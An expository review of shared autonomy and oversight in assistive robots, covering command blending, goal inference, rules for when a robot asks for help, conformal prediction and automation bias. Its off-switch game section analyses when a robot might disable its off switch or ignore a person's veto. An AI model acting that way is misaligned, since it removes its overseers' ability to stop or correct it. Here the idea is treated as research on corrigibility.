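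*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposes that a should depend on how confident the robot is about the user's goal. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off distance beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 40 centimetres, a hand 30 centimetres from a cup gives a confidence of 0.25, and a hand 50 centimetres away gets no help.

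### Working out which cup the user wants

The robot could ask the user for the goal, but some goals are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to set down a glass or how large a piece of food to cut. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, therefore infer it from the user's joystick movements with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) · P(goal) / Σ P(movement | g) · P(g)

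The sum in the denominator runs over every possible goal g. Suppose there are two cups on a table and the robot initially considers them equally likely. The user pushes the joystick in a direction that has a likelihood of 0.8 if she wants the first cup and 0.3 if she wants the second. The probability of the first cup becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

If she makes another movement with the same likelihoods, it rises to about 0.88.

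The likelihoods come from a model of how people steer. For each goal, the robot calculates the effort of making the user's movement and then taking the best route, and subtracts the effort of taking the best route from the start. The likelihood falls exponentially as this difference grows. A push straight at the first cup is more likely if the user wants that cup, because it wastes no effort toward that goal but some toward the other.

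The robot must leave its own movements out of this calculation. If it predicts that she wants the first cup, moves the arm toward it and then counts that movement as evidence, its confidence in the prediction will keep rising. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the probabilities only from the user's joystick input.

### How blending can go wrong

Suppose there is a vase between the hand and the cup. The user steers forward and to the left to get around it, while the robot's command is forward and to the right. Either route would work. With a at 0.5, the two sideways parts cancel out, and the hand goes straight into the vase. Javdani and colleagues, citing Trautman, attribute this kind of failure to blending two decisions without evaluating the resulting movement. A collision check could stop the hand in time, but the robot and the user would still have to agree on a side.

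Blending systems of this kind also don't help until they have identified a single goal. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, with several pieces of food close together on a plate, the robot took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough of the goal to help, and it assisted for only 31 per cent of the time. Before it started helping, users had already done the hardest part, which was turning the fork to point downwards.

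### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues' alternative is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals. For each action, the robot works out how much it would cost to reach each goal after taking that action, multiplies each cost by the probability of the goal, and adds the results:

best action = the a that minimises Σ P(g) · Q(g, u, a)

In this formula, a is an action by the robot, no longer its share of control. Q is the cost of taking that action, given the user's command u, and then continuing optimally to goal g.

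In the example with two cups, suppose that moving towards the first cup leads to a total cost of 4 if the user wants that cup and 10 if she wants the second. Moving forward between them leads to a total cost of 5 if she wants the first cup and 6 if she wants the second. After her first joystick movement, the first cup has a probability of 0.73, so moving towards it has an expected cost of 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 10, or about 5.6. Moving forward has an expected cost of about 5.3, so the robot moves forward, even though she probably wants the first cup. After her second movement, the expected cost is about 4.7 for moving towards the first cup and 5.1 for moving forward, so the robot turns towards the first cup.

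Calculating the best action exactly would take too long, because the robot would have to consider everything it might learn later. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes the robot will know the goal after the next step. With this shortcut, the robot can update the command 50 times a second. It also never moves the arm just to see how the user reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because people find such tests frustrating.

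The method could prevent the collision with the vase if the costs included obstacles. In the experiments, the costs depended only on the distance to the target, so they did not protect the arm from collisions. The method also assumes that the user has a fixed goal and doesn't change her behaviour in response to the robot.

Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) drop that last assumption in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. Their robot estimates how willing a user is to adapt and tries to guide her towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against her preference, while keeping her trust. She might welcome this if she has picked an awkward way to grasp a bottle, but guiding her away from the bottle she wants to drink from comes close to the paternalism that Liedo objects to in home-care robots.

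### Speed and the sense of control

Earlier researchers had found conflicting results about how much help people wanted. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid blending, which adds little to the user's command even when the robot is confident, with aggressive blending, which adds a lot even when the robot is unsure. Their user study also varied the task's difficulty and whether the robot had predicted the goal correctly. They concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

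Javdani and colleagues compared their method with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in a grasping experiment. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each method. They were significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, although not to a statistically significant degree. One participant admitted to being a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

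The second experiment used a harder task. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using an assistive arm with a two-way joystick. Each person had five tries with direct control, blending, the new method and full autonomy. The analysis excluded one person who had not understood the instructions.

More assistance generally meant less work. Full autonomy was the fastest, followed by the new method, and blending was not significantly faster than direct control. Participants succeeded more often with the new method than with blending or direct control, and eight of the 22 never had to switch the joystick's mode while using it. They felt most in control with direct control, followed by blending, the new method and full autonomy. But this time they liked the new method better than blending. They may have been more willing to give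 up control because the task was harder and because the new method helped them at the start, when they needed it most.

The fully autonomous robot was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it chose the bite itself. One participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. A robot that let people choose a bite and then did the rest might have been more popular. With the new method, when the camera got a bite's position slightly wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

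The same approach can also help when the person works with their own hands alongside the robot. In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. When the robot kept updating its estimate of which box the person would wrap next, people spent less time waiting, and their hands less often came too close to the robot's. The whole job did not consistently finish sooner, because a robot that committed to one box could use a faster motion planner.

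### Sharing control with a learned robot

In these experiments, the researchers had specified the possible goals and how to score different ways of reaching them. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends the output of such a model with a user's commands without retraining the model or trying to infer the user's goal.

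They tested three rules. Under even blending, the user and the model have equal shares of control whenever the user moves the joystick. Under takeover, the user has full control while moving it. The third rule sets the model's share by the angle between its command and the user's. The model gets almost all of the control if the commands point the same way, half if they are at right angles, and almost none if they point in opposite directions. Under all three rules, the model has full control once the user lets go.

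Fourteen able-bodied people tried these rules and direct remote control on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched through a webcam and did not know which rule was active. The workload scores in the table are the participants' own ratings, from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time under human control, real arm | Workload, real arm |
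|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Direct remote control | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Even blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |

On the real arm, every form of sharing beat either the model or the person working alone. Nobody ranked direct control first, and takeover received six of the 13 first-place votes. In simulation, blending the two commands equally was no better than direct control. This was probably because one task required people to push against the model's movement for some time, and an equal blend cancels out equal commands in opposite directions.

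Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can still drive an object into an obstacle. Even the rule based on agreement handles the vase example badly, because the forward-left and forward-right commands are at right angles, so each gets half the weight. The user can retreat by pushing against the model's direction, or use takeover, which avoids averaging. In their results, takeover did well on success, workload and preference, and it is the simplest of the three rules to explain.

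The benefit depended on how capable the model and the person already were. On another set of simulated kitchen tasks, the model alone completed 91.3 per cent of the steps, and human help raised this only to 94.9 per cent. On ten altered tasks, an expert operator succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with direct control, slightly more often than with sharing, but sharing cut the average time from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13 seconds.

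Zhou and colleagues measured workload and preference but did not ask people how much they felt in control, so their results don't establish whether people feel less in control with learned robots, as they did in Javdani and colleagues' experiments. Studies across the field are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues found that research on robots driven by language models is still largely exploratory and uses a wide range of set-ups and measures.

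### Do disabled users want something different?

Much of this research is meant for people who cannot easily use their arms, but the experiments by Javdani and colleagues and the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested people without this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who controlled the robot arm from home using large joysticks and what shoulder movement he had. On the real arm, sharing control made him 15.5 per cent faster with the same success rate. But he rated the workload of direct control at 27.5, lower than the 36.7 to 44.2 he gave the three forms of sharing, and he ranked direct control first.

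Zhou and colleagues think that his extensive experience with robot arms may explain his preference, so his disability may not be the reason. They also cite an earlier study by Gopinath and colleagues in which some participants preferred to keep control even when this did not give the best performance. Four of the 17 participants in that study had spinal cord injuries.

For *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) recruited ten people with mobility impairments to try a robot that fed them pieces of fruit. In the low-autonomy version, they chose how the fork pierced the fruit, how it approached their mouth and when. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. Participants tried each automated version twice, once when it worked and once with a deliberate error. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot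 and answered questions online.

Neither group showed a statistically significant preference for any level of autonomy. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The low-autonomy robot also did far more than a robot under direct control, because it planned and carried out every movement itself. One participant who owned a robot arm estimated that feeding himself a piece of fruit by direct control would take about 45 minutes, whereas the average trial in the study took a minute and a half.

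The six participants with the most severe impairments rated the robot higher than the other four did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder impairments expected more of it. This difference did not depend on the level of autonomy, so it is not evidence that people with severe impairments want the robot to make more of the decisions. The study also had no able-bodied group, so it cannot show whether disabled people as a whole differ from able-bodied people in what they want.

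One participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. Another thought autonomy was better for most things until something went wrong, and suggested that the robot ask him how to proceed if it failed to pick up a piece of food.

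## When should a robot stop and ask?

The participant who wanted a feeding robot to consult him after a failed bite would probably have tired of being asked before every bite. Whether a robot should ask depends on how often it and the person would each get the decision wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

Let p be the chance that the robot makes an error if it decides alone, q the chance that the person makes one, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected loss of pL. Asking costs c and still leaves an expected loss of qL, because the person may be wrong too. The robot should therefore ask when pL is greater than qL + c, which is the same as

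(p − q)L > c

The left-hand side is the value of the person's answer, an example of what decision theorists call the value of information.

Suppose the robot at the sink has to choose a brush for a pan, and we measure losses in minutes of the owner's time. The wrong brush would ruin the pan, which counts as 200 minutes, and answering a question takes 2. The robot would choose wrongly 5 per cent of the time and the owner 1 per cent. Acting alone has an expected loss of 0.05 × 200, or 10 minutes. Asking has an expected loss of 2 + 0.01 × 200, or 4 minutes, so the robot should ask.

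Suppose the robot improves until it is wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time. Acting alone then loses 3 minutes on average and asking still loses 4, so the robot should no longer ask, even though the owner is still the better judge. The break-even error rate is p = q + c/L, which is 2 per cent here and would be 11 per cent for a cheap pan that takes only 20 minutes to replace.

A question can be more disruptive at some moments than at others, for instance if the person is already busy with another robot's request. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that assigns a penalty to interrupting, which is highest just after it has asked something and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot compares this penalty with its uncertainty about the person's goal, on a scale where 1 means all the goals are equally likely. In the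 earlier example with two cups, the uncertainty is about 0.84 once the first cup has a probability of 73 per cent. The robot waits if the penalty is 0.9 and asks if it has fallen to 0.7. This comparison has no term for L, so confusing two cups counts the same as confusing two bottles of medicine.

Some questions are not worth asking even when they take almost no effort to answer. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, an answer has no information value if it doesn't change what the system believes, what it may do, or which action is best. A robot that would use the soft sponge on any pan has no reason to ask what a pan is made of. When a robot asks a series of questions to learn someone's preferences, each answer usually leaves less to find out. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that such a robot should stop when the burden of even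 the best remaining question outweighs its value. If the same useful question comes up every evening, a one-off change such as a separate rack for non-stick pans may take less effort than answering it each time.

Because the rule counts only errors, a robot that predicts its owner's wishes perfectly has no reason to ask her anything, even about the decisions that Liedo would leave to the user.

### When the robot misjudges its own error rate

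Of the four numbers, p is probably the hardest for a robot to estimate. If the robot at the sink is wrong 5 per cent of the time but estimates 1.5 per cent, it acts alone and loses 10 minutes on average instead of 4. If it is wrong 1.5 per cent of the time but estimates 5 per cent, it asks needlessly and loses 4 minutes instead of an average of 3. Overconfidence can lose more time here because an unnecessary question wastes at most 4 minutes, while failing to ask can waste up to 196. A misjudgement does no harm if the estimate stays on the same side of the break-even point as the true value, so a robot that estimates 3 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent still asks.

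Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested how well current AI models make this choice. They made a simulated robot arm fail at picking up and placing objects, for example by weakening its grip or hiding the target, so they knew the cause of every failure. A model then had to diagnose the failure and choose a repair, or ask first. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair, 11 in total for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. The "human" was a script that named the right cause 80 per cent of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15 per cent of the time, and named a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time.

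If every reply named a cause, Pathak and Krishna's formula would reduce to the rule above. Because some replies are unhelpful, asking is worthwhile once the model's chance of a wrong diagnosis exceeds about 41 per cent. For a model that is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the expected total penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. For one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for asking a question is 6, the break-even point rises to 76 per cent, and if it is 10, asking is never worthwhile.

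Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. None of the models changed how often it asked in response to the cost of a question, even when that cost rose fourfold, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type checked for the effect of answer order, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of answers to the beginning cut its use from at least 78 per cent to at most 6 per cent. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and on stated costs, and ignore its confidence.

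They also found that a robot may already have the answer to the question it would ask. When an object slipped out of the gripper, the best image classifier identified the cause only about 55 per cent of the time, but a classifier that used the robot's force sensors was right 99 per cent of the time. Once they had the force readings as text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. Checking another sensor first would often avoid interrupting the person. However, the possible causes in these tests were already sorted into three categories, which would not be the case in a real kitchen.

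### Conformal prediction

Many robots still use some measure of a model's confidence to decide when to ask for help. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen instructions, describes systems that ask when the confidence scores of the top two options are too close. Such a cut-off is hard to choose if the scores are unreliable. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cut-off based on how the scores behaved in earlier cases with known answers.

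*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, which serves as its confidence.

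Before deploying the robot, its developers collect calibration cases and mark the correct option in each. Each case's score measures how badly the model did and equals 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a confidence of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7.

The developers then choose an error rate ε and sort the N scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

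(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined list. In 18 of them, it is no higher than the threshold, a probability of 90 per cent. With fewer than nine calibration cases at the same error rate, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the robot would have to treat every option as plausible.

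Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25, and acts alone only if exactly one option remains. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and it got 0.92, only that option would remain, and the robot would go ahead.

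For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct option at any step, so the error rate applies to the entire task.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of options will contain the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time, however unreliable the model's confidence is. That figure is an average over many cases and many possible calibration sets. A calibration set of nineteen cases could be unusually easy by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold until they could be 99 per cent sure that, with their particular calibration set, the options would include the correct one often enough.

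The 90 per cent guarantee also covers all the robot's decisions together, including those where it asks. If it asks in 50 out of 100 cases, and the correct option is always in the set in those cases, it could be wrong in 10 of the other 50, or one in five of its unaided actions, and still satisfy the guarantee. The method also does not account for how serious a mistake is. Unless the designer calibrates dangerous tasks separately, the same error rate applies to putting a metal bowl in the microwave and to picking the wrong piece of fruit.

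A correct set leads to a completed task only if the person chooses correctly, the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Ren and colleagues name all three as limitations.

The guarantee can fail in a new setting because the new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen might meet cast-iron pans and baby bottles in a home, and nothing ensures that its old threshold suits them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the damage. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the two settings, the guaranteed error rate rises from ε to at most

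ε + (2d − d²) · N/(N + 1)

With 19 cases, an ε of 10 per cent and a d of 0.1, the upper limit on the error rate is about 28 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower, but a fairly small change in the surroundings removes most of the assurance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) tries to restore it by generating artificial data that resemble the changed environment. In simulation, its method planned movements safely in both familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, but the method does not decide when the robot should ask for help.

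### Tests of robots that ask

Ren and colleagues first tried KnowNo on a simulated table of blocks and bowls, with vague instructions such as moving "a few blocks". Over 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity, KnowNo stayed closest to the target success rate of 85 per cent. Methods that only prompted the language model to report whether it was certain did not let the user set a success rate.

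Ren and colleagues then used two real robots: an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent, and a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. They mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. They adjusted that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

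| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help was clearly useful, and KnowNo needed fewer requests than Simple Set to produce plans of the same quality. But the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, because it could fail physically, for instance by dropping a bowl, even when its plan was correct. The robots also asked often, and the sorting arm requested help at least once in 92 per cent of its trials. Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less.

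A robot with a weaker language model asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, the planner still met its target but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases.

### Fewer questions, and different kinds of help

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the language model to produce smaller sets, to try to reduce the number of questions. Their small model chose among six actions in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. With a 95 per cent target, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary training on the task cut this to 12.7 per cent of steps, and their method to 9.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task. They also tested both trained versions in 80 scenarios with a different grid and different objects, without recalibrating. Both still met the target,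 which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover these changed conditions.

A robot can be uncertain because an instruction is ambiguous or because the task is too hard for it, and asking what the user meant solves only the first problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that distinguishes the two. The system generates several possible movements, predicts their results, describes each result in words, and adds "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction then narrows the list. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user to clarify. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm and correct the movement, and later learns from the correction.

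When a real robot arm used Yuan and colleagues' system to put a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6 per cent of the steps. That compares with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent respectively. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken clarification as a single step, which favours their system if answering takes longer than that. Their tests also showed that more reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a model's judgement of its own uncertainty. When they prompted the model to reason step by step, it often found ambiguity where there was none, and in some tests it asked almost every time.

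In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on the results of whole tasks, so failures caused by a clumsy gripper count as well as those caused by a bad plan. Their software estimates how far each movement differs from what an expert would do and requests the expert's help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run tasks with many candidate thresholds and count the failures. Suppose a user tolerates a 10 per cent failure rate and one candidate fails once in 50 runs. If its true failure rate were 10 per cent, a result that good would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The method requires even stronger evidence than this when it tests many candidates, and it picks the passing candidate with the fewest requests. Average success on simulated tasks was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points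 higher than for a similar system that never asked, partly because of the expert's skill.

### The off-switch game

In all these systems, the designer decides that the robot will ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that chooses whatever it expects to be best would let a person stop it. A robot that treats its goal as certain may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

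In the game, the robot aims to get the best result for the person but is unsure how much the person would value an action it is considering. It can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A person who knows the true value would allow the good action and veto the bad one, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone and deferring to her, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

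Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the action could be good or bad given the robot's information. The person's veto is useful because it depends on the action's value, whereas a shutdown caused by a lightning strike would stop good and bad actions alike. The game doesn't account for delay, so when time matters, the robot would have to subtract the value lost by waiting, as in the rule for asking.

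### People who err or don't pay attention

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Someone who errs half the time has a 0.5 probability of allowing an action, whether it is good or bad. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = −1, which is better than acting at once but worse than switching off. In this example, deferring is the best choice only if the person errs less than about 43 per cent of the time.

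The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more reliable a person's judgment must be to make asking worthwhile. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, and stopping is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 on average. Asking a person who always judges correctly raises this to 9.5, but asking one who errs 10 per cent of the time lowers it to 8.45, so the robot would do slightly better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. The same calculation would lead an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult.

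People may be more careful when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes fewer mistakes as the loss from them grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that their assumptions about such mistakes and about the robot's beliefs are usually unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) continue the debate.

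Making the robot very unsure of what its owner wants would encourage it to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what its owner likes will propose poor actions, and the owner's veto can only stop them, not supply better ones. They also acknowledge that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn an action's value in some other way, it might disable the off switch, find out the value, and then decide for itself.

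Inattention is a different problem from bad judgement. Suppose a supervisor correctly judges every request she looks at but approves the rest automatically. In the first example, deferring to her is worth 6 when she looks and −2 when she doesn't, so it is better than switching off only if she looks at more than a quarter of the requests. How often real supervisors look has to be measured.

She might also not respond. At the fifth of Sheridan's levels, the robot then does nothing, and the request is worth 0. At the sixth, the robot goes ahead, and the request is worth −2. Going ahead would be the better default for the safer action, which is worth 8.5 on average.

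## How well do people oversee and help robots?

A robot gains nothing from asking a supervisor who approves every request without looking, and even an attentive supervisor may misjudge what she sees. The rule for when to ask used a fixed error rate for the supervisor, but her error rate depends partly on which tasks the robot leaves to her. She may make few mistakes when she washes the pans herself, and many more when she only checks on a robot that rarely makes a mistake.

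### The tasks that are left over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for a person. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers control a physical process. Designers who think human operators are unreliable may try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators are also expected to monitor the computer and take over if it fails.

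When automation does the routine work, the operator handles only rare, difficult cases, without the practice that would have prepared her for them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct herself. She also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from her own clumsy adjustment. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than routine work would require. A remote driver who steers delivery robots only when they are stuck would be in a similar position, because he never practises on a clear pavement.

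This loss of skill, often called deskilling, may get worse with each generation of workers. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the workers who replaced them would never learn the same skills.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and it does not show that automation does more harm than good overall. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its operators rescue it 90 times, which leaves 10 accidents. A better machine fails only 5 times a year, but its operators are so out of practice that they rescue it only half the time. That leaves 2.5 accidents a year on average, so the plant is safer even though its operators have become much worse at their job.

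### Watching for a rare failure

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth on vigilance, or sustained attention, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, although someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

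An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a robot's wheels began to drag, the software might steer against the pull and keep the robot on course. The supervisor would see the robot driving normally until the software could no longer correct for the drag and the robot suddenly went off course.

Ordinary drivers do this monitoring in partly automated cars. At the Society of Automotive Engineers' Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The safety driver of an Uber test car failed to watch the road before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals.

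In two driving-simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, drivers needed to intervene about every three minutes. They responded quickly to obvious events such as a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often didn't react to certain failures of the automation itself. Events requiring intervention would probably be much rarer on a real road, which would make it harder to stay alert.

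Earlier studies of how partial automation affects drivers' mental workload had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). In some studies the effect was unfavourable, while in others workload was similar to that of manual driving.

### Taking over after a failure

Someone who notices a failure at once may still not understand the situation well enough to deal with it. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a book has no such time to prepare. If she needs five seconds to take control at 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels almost 140 metres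 in that time. She may also take hold of the wheel well before she understands the traffic around her.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. They thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working things out to passively taking in information. Passengers often fail to learn a route for much the same reason, even if they look out of the window the whole way.

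In 2014, researchers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given step or took on later steps. The steps, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

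| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve normal work and make failures harder to handle. The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose the action. In those experiments, the correlation with automation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This is a reason to let a person who may have to take over from a robot keep making some of the choices, even if the robot could make them faster.

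These figures come from rankings, so they don't show how much worse people became. The −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and the participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Individual results also varied, with two experiments finding better situation awareness with more automation and two finding a higher workload.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that simple experiments cannot reveal. They would rather derive design principles by observing complex work. The experiments still show that the trade-off can occur, but a company could not use them to calculate how well its staff would rescue its robots.

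### Accepting the machine's proposal

A robot that asks for approval usually tells the person what it plans to do, which can influence their judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. NASA's report *Automation* points out that cockpit decision aids can cause this bias, although designers introduced them to reduce human error.

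Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which a computer sometimes prompted people to do the wrong thing. When it did, they made errors 65 per cent of the time, although their flight instruments contradicted the prompt. When the instruments clearly showed that action was needed but the computer gave no prompt, people with the computer erred about 41 per cent of the time, while people without one missed only 3 per cent of the same events. The second result is more worrying for robots that ask for help, because a supervisor may assume all is well when a robot doesn't ask.

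People can also trust a machine too little. Hobbs and Li report that people generally start out assuming automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. In one study of automatic ground collision avoidance, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. Frequent false alarms can have the same effect.

It is also unclear how a busy supervisor will behave. Hobbs and Li write that an overloaded operator may rely on automation more. But Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko, who found that operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overruled it much more often when they were busy. She also cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

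### Novices and experts

Most evidence on how well people oversee automated systems comes from aircraft, cars and industrial control. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) instead studied people supervising a robot. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Monash University. They watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and eventually get stuck in each, for example in a narrow passage or at a dead end. They could help once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare exactly when each person stepped in.

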